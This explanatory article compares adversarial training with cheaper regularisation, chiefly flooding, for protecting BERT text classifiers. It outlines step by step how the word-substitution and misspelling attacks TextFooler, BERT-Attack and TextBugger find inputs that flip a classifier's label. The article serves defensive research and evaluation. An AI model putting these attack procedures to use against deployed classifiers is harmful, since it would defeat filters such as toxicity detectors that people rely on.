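# Regularisation as a cheaper alternative to adversarial training for text classifiers

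## How are text classifiers attacked, and how is a defence scored?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. It might label a film review positive or negative, assign a news item to one of four topics, or mark a forum comment as toxic or harmless. Most of the classifiers in this line of research build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They classify ordinary text very accurately, but swapping a few well-chosen words can often change the classifier's answer while changing little for a human reader. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, and the procedure for finding it an adversarial attack.

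The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss (its measure of error) so that it learns to resist such perturbations. This multiplies the computation needed, because the perturbations have to be rebuilt throughout training. Several groups have instead proposed regularisation, a family of small changes to training that keep a model from fitting its examples too closely or too confidently and that need close to the same computation as ordinary training. Judging whether regularisation protects as well requires knowing how the attacks work and what the usual scores measure.

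### From a language model to a classifier

BERT-base, the version used in most of these experiments, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Its developers set those weights by pre-training the model to fill in missing words across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a labelled task.

A text enters the model as a series of words or, for rarer words, word pieces. For each of them the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents it. The layers transform these vectors, and a final layer produces one raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

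p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the raw scores for two classes are 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

The usual loss for one text is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.13 when that probability is 0.88 and about 2.1 when it is 0.12. It reaches zero only when the model gives the correct class all the probability, so long training on the same texts tends to push a model towards extreme confidence.

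Training reduces the loss in a series of gradient steps. In each step, the training program computes the average loss on a batch of texts in a forward pass, then computes the gradient in a backward pass. The gradient lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and the program uses it to move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a study of one of the low-compute defences, fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences with about 67,000 training examples. With 32 texts per batch, an epoch on SST-2 takes roughly 2,100 gradient steps.

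### An attack that sees only probabilities

Three attacks recur in this literature, and all can work without access to the classifier's weights. The attacker submits a text and uses only the probabilities the classifier returns. Each submission counts as one query. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later studies use most.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a deletion flips the label by itself, add the rise in the probability of the new label. Sort the words by this score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
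2. For the top word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from a table of embeddings designed to pull synonyms together. Keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence. Discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, places the new sentence too far from the old one. Query the classifier with the rest.
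4. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

One film review in Jin and colleagues' tests read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the predicted label flipped. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% while changing 22% of the words. Most of that drop depends on the ranking in step 1, since accuracy fell only to 80.8% when the researchers changed the same share of words but picked them at random.

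In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) kept the scheme but changed the source of the substitutes. Their attack ranks words by masking them, then takes candidates from a pre-trained BERT, which predicts likely words for each position from the whole sentence. The candidates therefore tend to fit their context, whereas a neighbour from a fixed table may not. Likely words are not always synonyms, since "I like the dog" is as fluent as "I like the cat". The attack leaves the original word visible during prediction to keep the candidates close to its meaning, and for sentiment tasks it filters out antonyms with a dictionary. Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per text, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

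*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an older attack that adds misspellings. The attack makes five variants of an important word by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character ("fo0lish") or replacing the word with a near neighbour in embedding space. It keeps the variant that most lowers the model's confidence. Human readers can easily understand a misspelled word, but a model with a fixed vocabulary no longer recognises it, and BERT may split it into unfamiliar pieces. When the attacker can see only the model's output probabilities, TextBugger ranks sentences first and then the words inside them, which takes fewer queries on long documents.

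*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software library that builds every attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The three attacks share a goal (any wrong label) and a broadly similar word-by-word search, but differ in their transformations and constraints. Most of the later defence studies run their attacks through this library.

### Words are discrete, embeddings are not

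Attacks on image classifiers can work differently. A pixel can change by any small amount, so an attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and nudge every pixel in the harmful direction. Text offers no such small steps, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". Embeddings do vary continuously, however, and the usual forms of adversarial training for language models exploit this. An inner search looks for the perturbation δ of the embeddings e that raises the loss L the most within a size limit ε, and the weights θ then move to lower the loss at that point:

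min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(e + δ), y) ]

PGD (projected gradient descent), the classic version, builds δ over several gradient steps, and those extra steps make it expensive.

The perturbed vector e + δ is usually not the embedding of any word. A real substitution replaces one word's embedding with another's, which may be much farther away than ε, and an attacker may replace several words at once. Robustness to perturbations within ε therefore does not guarantee robustness to substitutions. A model may also withstand every synonym that an attacker would try, yet be fooled by a perturbation towards a part of embedding space that contains no words.

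Experiments show partial and uneven transfer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences under common attack settings. On AG News, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 24.8%, whereas adding attacked texts to the training set raised it to 38.6%. The size of the perturbation matters a good deal. When Li and colleagues let FreeLB, a relative of PGD, search a larger region with more steps, it beat every earlier defence in their comparison. The dataset also matters. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.3% to 28.1% on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, but only from 6.4% to 6.9% on MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, note that researchers often blame the limited success of these methods on perturbations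 that poorly represent real adversarial text. Theory can't predict how much protection a model gains, so it has to be tested by attacking the trained model with actual words.

### The four scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change the prediction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, counting only texts that the model originally classified correctly, since the others need no attack. The query count is the average number of times the attack queries the model per text, and a higher count suggests that the model is harder to attack.

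On SST-2, the undefended BERT of Liu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and an accuracy of 10.8% under TextFooler. Out of 1,000 texts it would classify 927 correctly before the attack and 108 after it, so the attack overturns 819 of 927:

success rate = 1 − 10.8/92.7 ≈ 88.3%

The published figure is 88.4%, a difference that rounding explains. TextFooler made about 112 queries per text.

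An attack's success rate depends on which reviews are included in the denominator. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the library's documentation, gives an example in which a model classifies 157 of 200 reviews correctly and 29 of those survive the attack. The success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. Dividing the 128 successes by all 200 reviews would give 64% and make the model look more robust, because every review it misclassified before the attack would count as a failed attack.

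The formula can also be used to check published tables. For undefended BERT on IMDB under BERT-Attack, Liu and colleagues report 95.0% clean accuracy, 20.3% accuracy under attack and a success rate of 76.1%, but the formula gives 78.6%. Although they attacked a random 800 texts and measured clean accuracy on the full test set, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

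Query counts deserve less weight than the other scores because they grow with the length of the text and can fall even when accuracy under attack rises. On IMDB, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 24.5% to 26.3%, while the queries per text fell from 1,533 to 1,194.

Attack scores depend on the limits the experimenter sets for the attacker. In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues let an attack change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, try at most 50 synonyms per word, and make at most 50 queries per word of text. Other studies set different limits and train their models differently. The table shows undefended BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News in three of them.

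| Study | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 12.5% | 10.6% | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 19.1% | 27.2% | 23.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 20.5% | 6.5% | 42.7% |

BERT-Attack is the weakest of the three attacks in the 2021 study but by far the strongest in the 2022 study, so a defence's score means little without an undefended baseline from the same experiment to compare it with.

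### What the scores miss

An attack counts as successful when the label flips and the text passes the automatic checks, even if its meaning has changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably correct. In the same study, people rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the 4 that stands for "agree". The lists of substitutes are part of the problem. According to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), attacks that use WordNet, a lexical database, ignore the differences between the senses of a word.

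The papers that introduced the attacks report more favourable results. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and attacked film reviews the same label 92% of the time. With BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% when judging whether one sentence follows from another. So attacks on sentiment tasks usually preserve the correct label, even when they change the exact meaning. But much of the attacks' success depends on loose checks of meaning and grammar. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, until raters on average roughly agreed that the meaning was preserved. The success rate against BERT then fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

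Low accuracy under attack therefore overstates how fragile a classifier is to paraphrases that preserve meaning. The measure can also count a defended model as more robust for still labelling the baffling motorbike example "positive" when that label no longer fits.

Attacks are slow, so Liu and colleagues attacked only 800 texts each from IMDB, AG News and QNLI. At an accuracy of 40%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two for one defence over another may be due to chance. Wang and Lin argue for attacking the entire test set.

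The attacks also stay the same while defences change. Wang and Lin point out that the two widely used attack libraries contain no methods from after 2020. A determined attacker would adapt the ranking or the search to a new defence, which a fixed recipe cannot do. This is most worrying for defences that alter the model's probabilities, because the attacks are guided by small changes in those probabilities, and extreme confidence can hide them. The effect could be large. In the random-word experiment, where the attack had no ranking to guide it, an undefended BERT kept 80.8% accuracy on AG News instead of 12.5%.

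## Why is adversarial training expensive, and how far can its cost be cut?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the training program must search for a harmful perturbation for every batch of texts before it updates the model's weights. Each step of that search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Researchers have reduced the computation by reusing calculations and shortening the search, and one group trains only a small add-on to the model. In timed comparisons, the best-known shortcuts for text still took roughly two to four times as long as fine-tuning.

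### How PGD searches for a perturbation

The min-max objective from the previous section depends on finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the size limit ε. No formula gives that δ for a network as complicated as BERT, so PGD approximates it by moving uphill in short steps. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, describe the procedure for a language model, which runs as follows for each batch:

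1. Look up the embeddings e of the words and set the perturbation δ to zero or to a little random noise.
2. Run the model on e + δ to get the loss (the forward pass), then compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ (the backward pass).
3. Move δ a fixed distance α in the direction of g, which raises the loss.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. This is the "projection" in the method's name.
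5. Return to step 2 until δ has moved K times.
6. Run the model once more on e + δ, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them to lower the loss.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 amount to

δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

where Π is the projection and ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The embeddings of a 19-word sentence, the average length in SST-2, contain about 14,600 numbers. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss in all of those directions at once, which is why gradient search is practical at all.

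Training compute can be measured in passes, where one pass is a forward pass together with its backward pass. PGD with K search steps needs K passes to craft the perturbation and one more to update the weights, so *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. Liu and colleagues used five search steps, as did Wang and Lin. With five steps, ten epochs on SST-2 take about 126,000 passes instead of about 21,000. Extra hardware can't run the steps in parallel, because each one starts from the perturbation produced by the previous one.

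The size limit barely affects the compute needed, and sometimes it doesn't affect the search either. Wang and Lin used steps of length 0.03, initial noise of size 0.05 and a limit of 1. Under the update rule above, the size of δ can't exceed 0.2 after five such steps, so the projection never changes δ.

Training with fewer steps takes less time but tends to give weaker protection. Shafahi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Training with two-step PGD took 34 hours, and the model had 17.1% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Seven-step PGD took 86 hours and reached 22.8%. Ordinary training took less than 14 hours.

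### Getting two gradients from one pass

A backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. The variants that need less compute use these weight gradients, which PGD does not use during its search.

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training updates the weights and the perturbation together after every pass. It repeats this m times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with seven-step projected gradient descent (PGD). Accuracy against a 20-step attack was 46.8% for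 free training and 45.8% for PGD training. Their clean accuracy was 86.0% and 87.3%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training.

Free training is harder to apply to text because it relies on having many epochs to divide. Image models often train for hundreds, but a text classifier that normally fine-tunes for ten would go through its data only once or twice at m = 8. Zhu and colleagues also point to stale gradients. Because the weights and the perturbation are updated at the same time, each responds to an outdated version of the other. In their experiments on textual entailment, one of five runs with free training failed to converge, although PGD had a similar failure on another task. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for images, in place of PGD, to reduce computation.

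FreeLB, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, avoids stale gradients by holding the weights still during the search. Over K passes it moves the perturbation just as PGD does, but it also collects the weight gradient at each point along the way. It then updates the weights once, using the average:

average gradient = (1/K) · Σ ∇_θ L(f_θ(e + δ_t), y), for t = 0 to K − 1

FreeLB has an effect like training on a batch K times larger, with each text appearing in K differently perturbed versions. It therefore needs K passes where PGD needs K + 1. With five steps, it needs five passes instead of six, or 17% fewer. The "free" in its name means free compared with PGD, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still adds significant overhead to ordinary training.

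The average includes the starting point, where the text carries only random noise, so FreeLB's perturbations are milder on average than those PGD trains on. This suits FreeLB's original purpose of improving clean accuracy. It raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Part of the gain depends on how FreeLB handles dropout, which is commonly used in fine-tuning and switches off a random part of the network at each pass. A perturbation crafted in one pass may therefore not suit the network in the next, so FreeLB keeps the same parts switched off for all K passes. With the larger model RoBERTa, this raised accuracy on textual entailment from 87.1% to 88.1%.

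Another way to reduce computation is to shorten the passes. YOPO, which Zhang and colleagues developed for images in 2019, computes most of the perturbation updates using only the network's first layer, holding the gradient from the deeper layers fixed for several updates. Zhu and colleagues adapted YOPO to RoBERTa and found that FreeLB gave better clean accuracy than YOPO on all three tasks they tried.

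### What the clock shows

Counting passes leaves out everything else a training program does, so timings are a useful check. Liu and colleagues timed one epoch of training with each of six methods on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

TAVAT, a form of adversarial training that Li and Qiu introduced in 2021, limits the size of the perturbation to each word piece instead of setting one limit for the whole text. It also stores past perturbations for the entries in the model's vocabulary and uses them as better starting points for each new search.

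InfoBERT adds two terms to the loss, both based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. One term discourages the model from retaining noise in the input. The other strengthens the link between the model's representation of the whole text and stable local features. Besides flooding, Liu and colleagues compare four defences, classing InfoBERT as regularisation and the other three as adversarial training.

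| Seconds per epoch | Fine-tuning | Flooding | TAVAT | FreeLB | PGD | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 260 | 272 | 967 | 1,041 | 1,305 | 2,174 |
| QNLI | 1,193 | 1,222 | 4,105 | 4,340 | 5,571 | 12,077 |
| IMDB | 1,059 | 1,087 | 4,609 | 4,457 | 5,664 | 19,279 |

PGD took 4.7 to 5.3 times as long as fine-tuning, somewhat less than the six times expected from its six passes. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, seven-step PGD also took less time than expected, at 6.9 times as long as ordinary training instead of eight. A likely reason is that a search step changes only a small perturbation, while an ordinary training step also updates every weight in the network. FreeLB took 20% to 22% less time than PGD, close to the 17% expected from the number of passes.

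Flooding added between 2% and 5% to fine-tuning time, much less than any of the adversarial methods. The difference matters most for long texts. Training on IMDB for ten epochs, as Liu and colleagues did, would take about 3 hours with fine-tuning or flooding, nearly 16 hours with PGD and about 54 hours with InfoBERT. The flooding times exclude the search for a good flood level, which can require many training runs.

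According to the paper's abstract, the approach can be 2 to 15 times faster than standard adversarial training. In the table, however, the other defences take between 3.4 times as long as flooding (TAVAT on QNLI) and 17.7 times as long (InfoBERT on IMDB). All the ratios above 5.2 are for InfoBERT. For the three methods that are plainly adversarial training, "three to five times faster" would be a fairer summary.

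Regularisation doesn't always need less computation than adversarial training. In this table, InfoBERT needed 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as PGD. Flooding adds little computation because it only changes how the program uses a loss it has already computed. InfoBERT adds more because it uses mutual information, which is hard to calculate in a large network, so training has to rely on additional estimates.

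However, it is unclear how InfoBERT's training time compares with PGD's. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports that InfoBERT is 1.3 times faster than PGD on SST-2 and 1.2 times faster on IMDB, whereas the Flooding-X table shows it as slower. The two papers share several authors and appeared in the same year, so the conflict probably reflects differences in settings such as the number of search steps. Even on the *PlugAT* figures, InfoBERT saves only about a fifth of PGD's time.

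Wang and Lin provide a second set of timings, from a different model and newer hardware. They trained RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT with 124 million weights, on one RTX 4090. Their version of SST-2 has only 6,920 training sentences, about a tenth of the usual. SIQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The table shows training time as a multiple of the time without a defence. It includes label smoothing and temperature scaling, two regularisation methods that discourage extreme confidence.

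| Training time relative to no defence | SST2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Temperature scaling adjusted by entropy | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These results broadly match those in the Flooding-X paper. Every regularisation method in this table stays within 30% of the undefended training time, while every form of adversarial training at least doubles it. The exact multiples are less reliable. PGD's multiple of 6.3 on SST2 is consistent with a count of six passes, but that count does not explain its 10.2 on MRPC. FreeLB's multiples are too low for a method that should need five passes per batch. On SST2 it took about 40% of PGD's time, compared with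 about 80% in Liu and colleagues' measurements. Differences in software may explain these discrepancies, and they make any single speed-up figure a poor guide to what another team would see.

Flooding-X also has a higher overhead here than flooding does in the earlier table, at 10% to 30% instead of 2% to 5%. Choosing the flood level may account for part of the difference.

### One search step instead of five

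If the number of search steps drives the cost, the obvious saving is to take only one. Researchers tried this with images long before anyone applied it to BERT. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, makes a single full-sized move:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Here sign(g) keeps only the sign of each entry in g, so every pixel changes by the same amount. Training then needs two passes per batch, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. Researchers dismissed the approach for years because the trained models resisted single-step attacks but failed against PGD.

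Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the success of single-step adversarial training depends on where the step starts. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD. When the training step started from zero, the model had a clean accuracy of 85.2% but an accuracy of 0.0% under attack. Starting from random noise raised accuracy under attack to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%. A step twice the size of the perturbation limit reduced it to 0.0% again. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist only the narrow type of perturbation used in training.

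Wong and colleagues' single-step training matches an older published result for PGD, 45.8% accuracy under attack, and on that basis they describe it as being as effective as PGD. When they gave seven-step PGD the same engineering improvements as their own method, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. Single-step training took about 12 minutes, so it saved more than four fifths of the time but lost between four and five percentage points of accuracy. The improvements, which included lower-precision arithmetic and a different learning-rate schedule, mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Free training took 785 minutes in its original form and 21 minutes in Wong and colleagues' version, though the network was also different.

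Catastrophic overfitting is still a concern in image research. *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training among its comparisons to test whether newer methods overcome the problem.

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, applied single-step adversarial training to BERT. They first checked whether PGD's extra steps achieve much in embedding space by comparing single-step and multi-step perturbations for 1,000 IMDB texts. The signs matched in more than 90% of entries, which suggests that most of the later steps push in a direction the first step had already found.

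In a second measurement, the perturbations of the same text in successive epochs agreed in 77% to 97% of entries. The resulting method, FAT, starts each search from random noise with the same signs as the previous epoch's perturbation. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already reused perturbations across epochs for images.

FAT needs two passes per text in each epoch, a third of what five-step PGD needs. But Yang and colleagues ran FAT for 30 epochs and compared it with PGD at 10, so both used 60 passes per text. On IMDB, FAT's accuracy under TextFooler was 70.8%, compared with the 26.3% they list for PGD. This result supports single-step training as a better use of the same computation, but it doesn't show that the same protection is possible with less computation. It also isn't a like-for-like comparison with Flooding-X, which used ten passes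 per text. Yang and colleagues copied the scores of the competing defences from the Flooding-X paper rather than rerunning them.

Ten epochs of FAT would take only twice as much computation as ten epochs of fine-tuning, but the model would be less robust than with longer training, because robustness on AG News and QNLI kept rising until about the thirtieth epoch. On IMDB, robustness dipped slightly after that, which Yang and colleagues attribute to perturbations becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. They saw nothing like the collapse to zero that Wong and colleagues found with images.

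To save more time, Yang and colleagues generated new perturbations only every second or third epoch and reused the stored ones in between. They estimate that this cuts training time by a quarter or a third, respectively, but they counted backward passes rather than timing the runs. On AG News, the longer interval lowered accuracy under TextFooler by about two points. On IMDB, it lowered accuracy by almost seven points under TextFooler and from 55.1% to 43.1% under BERT-Attack.

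Reusing perturbations also takes storage. Each perturbation has as many entries as the text's embeddings, so storing one for each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take about five billion numbers, or roughly 20 gigabytes at the usual precision. The basic version of FAT needs only the signs, which take up much less space.

### Training a small add-on

All the methods so far update every weight in the model. PlugAT freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional vectors instead. Five of them act as extra words at the start of the input. Another 35 go into each layer, where they influence how the model combines information from different words. The vectors and the small networks that generate them have 9.9 million trainable parameters, compared with 109 million in BERT.

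The training program searches for perturbations much as FreeLB does, but takes only two steps. After each step, it checks whether learning from the perturbed text would raise the loss on the clean original. If so, it discards the latest step and ends the search. This check protects clean accuracy but slightly reduces robustness. Removing it lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.6% to 91.5% and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 20.8% to 21.5%.

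Zheng and colleagues report that PlugAT trained 4.1 times faster than PGD on SST-2 and 6.1 times faster on IMDB, and almost twice as fast as FreeLB on both. Some of the gain probably comes from the short search and not from the frozen model, because the backward pass still has to go through every layer to reach the embeddings. If PGD takes about five times as long as fine-tuning, as in Liu and colleagues' table, PlugAT would take about as long as fine-tuning. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines timings from different hardware and possibly different numbers of steps. It also assumes that a fine-tuned model already exists. A team starting from scratch would have to fine-tune the model and then train the add-on.

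PlugAT protected about as well as PGD. It did slightly better under TextFooler on both datasets and slightly worse under TextBugger on SST-2 (41.8% against 43.4%). Its clean accuracy on IMDB was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% for the undefended model.

An add-on trained on one dataset can also work on another. Zheng and colleagues trained one on the short sentences of SST-2 and attached it to a model fine-tuned on IMDB's long reviews, where each pass takes much longer. Accuracy under TextFooler was 34.0%, close to the 36.1% from an add-on trained on IMDB. The reverse transfer worked less well. On SST-2, the add-on trained on IMDB gave 10.3%, compared with 20.8% for one trained on SST-2. Both datasets contain film reviews, so the result may not carry over to less similar tasks.

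Unlike the other methods, PlugAT also adds computation after training, because each layer has to process 40 extra vectors for every text. This adds little to a long IMDB review, but it roughly triples the input length for a typical SST-2 sentence of 19 words.

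## What does flooding do to training?

Flooding is a small change to the loss that stops it from settling at zero during training. When the loss on a batch falls below a chosen value, the flood level b, the gradient step goes uphill instead of downhill, so the loss rises again. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues introduced the method in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) to improve accuracy on unmodified test data, and tried it on images and synthetic data. Liu and colleagues later applied it to text classifiers under attack. There is a mathematical reason to expect flooding to lead to weights around which the loss is less steep, but it is much less certain that this makes a classifier robust to altered text.

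### Holding the loss above zero

Large networks can often learn to classify every training example correctly. Their training error is then zero, but their training loss can keep falling. With two classes, widening the correct class's lead in raw score from 2 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.0003 without changing the prediction. Ishida and colleagues argue that this last phase of training makes a model overconfident and can harm its performance on new data.

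Many regularisation methods discourage this only indirectly, for example by penalising large weights. Flooding sets a target for the loss itself. If J(θ) is the usual loss, training minimises this instead:

J̃(θ) = |J(θ) − b| + b

Above the flood level, the two losses are equal, so training is unchanged. Below it, J̃ equals 2b − J, so reducing J̃ means increasing J. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.25 stays at 0.25, but a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. The final "+ b" doesn't affect the gradient and only keeps the two losses equal above the flood level.

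In PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, the change takes one extra line after the program computes the loss:

flood = (loss - b).abs() + b

The backward pass then starts from `flood` instead of `loss`.

A model can still fit the training data when the flood level is low. If an example has a loss of 0.1, the model gives the correct class a probability of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, so it still classifies the example correctly. In Ishida and colleagues' image experiments, models trained at the best flood level often classified every training example correctly.

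Flooding helped most when some of the labels were wrong. On a synthetic two-class problem with 10% of the labels flipped, it raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6%. Stopping training at the best point achieved part of that gain without flooding, reaching 81.1%, and using both gave 83.9%. On CIFAR-10, flooding raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.6% when the images were randomly cropped and flipped, but made almost no difference when they weren't.

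Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) had less success with flooding. In *AdaFlood*, it slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 (from 90.4% to 90.1%) and CIFAR-100 (from 61.5% to 61.0%), even though they tuned the flood level on held-out data.

### One batch or the whole training set

Ishida and colleagues first define flooding for the average loss over the whole training set. Computing that average before every step would take too long, so in practice the program compares b with the loss on the current batch. The two versions can behave quite differently.

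Suppose that b is 0.1 and the training set consists of two batches with losses of 0.02 and 0.18. The average is 0.1, so the whole-set version has already reached its minimum. The batch version raises the loss on the first batch and lowers it on the second. Its modified loss is 0.18 on each batch, compared with 0.10 for the whole-set version.

Ishida and colleagues prove that the batch version is never lower than the whole-set version, so training with batches minimises an upper bound on the intended loss. The whole-set version reaches its minimum when the average loss is b, however unevenly the loss is spread across examples, but the batch version does so only when the loss on every batch is b. Because programs usually reshuffle the batches each epoch, a model could meet that condition every time only if it had a loss of b on every example.

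### Why a step down and a step up don't cancel

Once the loss is close to b, training alternates between descent and ascent. The steps would cancel if the gradient stayed the same, but it changes as the weights move. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why flooding might help against attacks. In their derivation, g(θ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and η is the learning rate, the number that scales each step:

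1. A descent step moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁ = θ₀ − η g(θ₀).
2. An ascent step then moves them to θ₂ = θ₁ + η g(θ₁).
3. Together, the steps move the weights by θ₂ − θ₀ = −η [g(θ₀) − g(θ₁)].
4. For a small step, g(θ₁) ≈ g(θ₀) − η H g(θ₀). Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move.
5. Substituting this into line 3 gives θ₂ − θ₀ ≈ −η² H g(θ₀).

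The gradient of ‖g‖², the squared length of g, is 2Hg. The result is therefore

θ₂ − θ₀ ≈ −(η²/2) ∇‖g(θ₀)‖²

A descent step followed by an ascent step thus has nearly the same effect as one descent step on ‖g‖² with a learning rate of η²/2. Since ‖g‖ measures how steep the loss is, the weights should drift towards places where it is less steep.

A loss with two weights, J = ½(x² + 10y²), shows the effect. Its curvature is 1 in the x direction and 10 in the y direction. The gradient is (x, 10y), and the learning rate is 0.05.

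| Weight | Curvature | After descent | After descent and ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.95x | 0.9975x |
| y | 10 | 0.50y | 0.75y |

The formula gives the final factors exactly because the gradient of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate. After ten such pairs of steps, x would be at 97.5% of its starting value and y at less than 6%.

Each pair of steps also lowers the loss. If x and y both start at 1, the first pair lowers it from 5.5 to 3.3. Holding the loss near b therefore takes slightly more ascent than descent. x stops shrinking when about 51% of the steps are uphill, but y keeps shrinking unless more than 63% are. Almost all of the remaining loss therefore ends up in the x direction, where ‖g‖² is a tenth as large as for the same loss in the y direction.

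A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so the example can't show a model moving from a narrow valley to a wide one. The bottom of a wide valley is a flat minimum, a set of weights around which the loss stays low. Many researchers believe that flat minima help a model on new data. The test loss is lowest at slightly different weights from the training loss, and this difference raises the test loss less in a wide valley.

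Ishida and colleagues expected flooding to reach flat minima by a random walk at a constant loss. In their plots of the loss around the weights of image models, the test loss did become lower and flatter during flooding. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, showed that the walk need not be random. They studied gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty on ‖g‖² to the loss. An efficient way to train with this penalty uses the difference between the gradients at two nearby points, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. They proved that a pair of flooding steps on opposite sides of b makes the same kind of update without the extra computation.

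In their theorem, the order of the steps determines which form of the penalty they match. Ascent followed by descent matches the "forward" form, which gave the best test accuracy in their image experiments with explicit regularisation. Descent followed by ascent, the order in Liu and colleagues' derivation, matches the less successful "backward" form. But in a long run of alternating steps, each step can be paired with the one before or after it, so the theorem doesn't show which form flooding resembles more.

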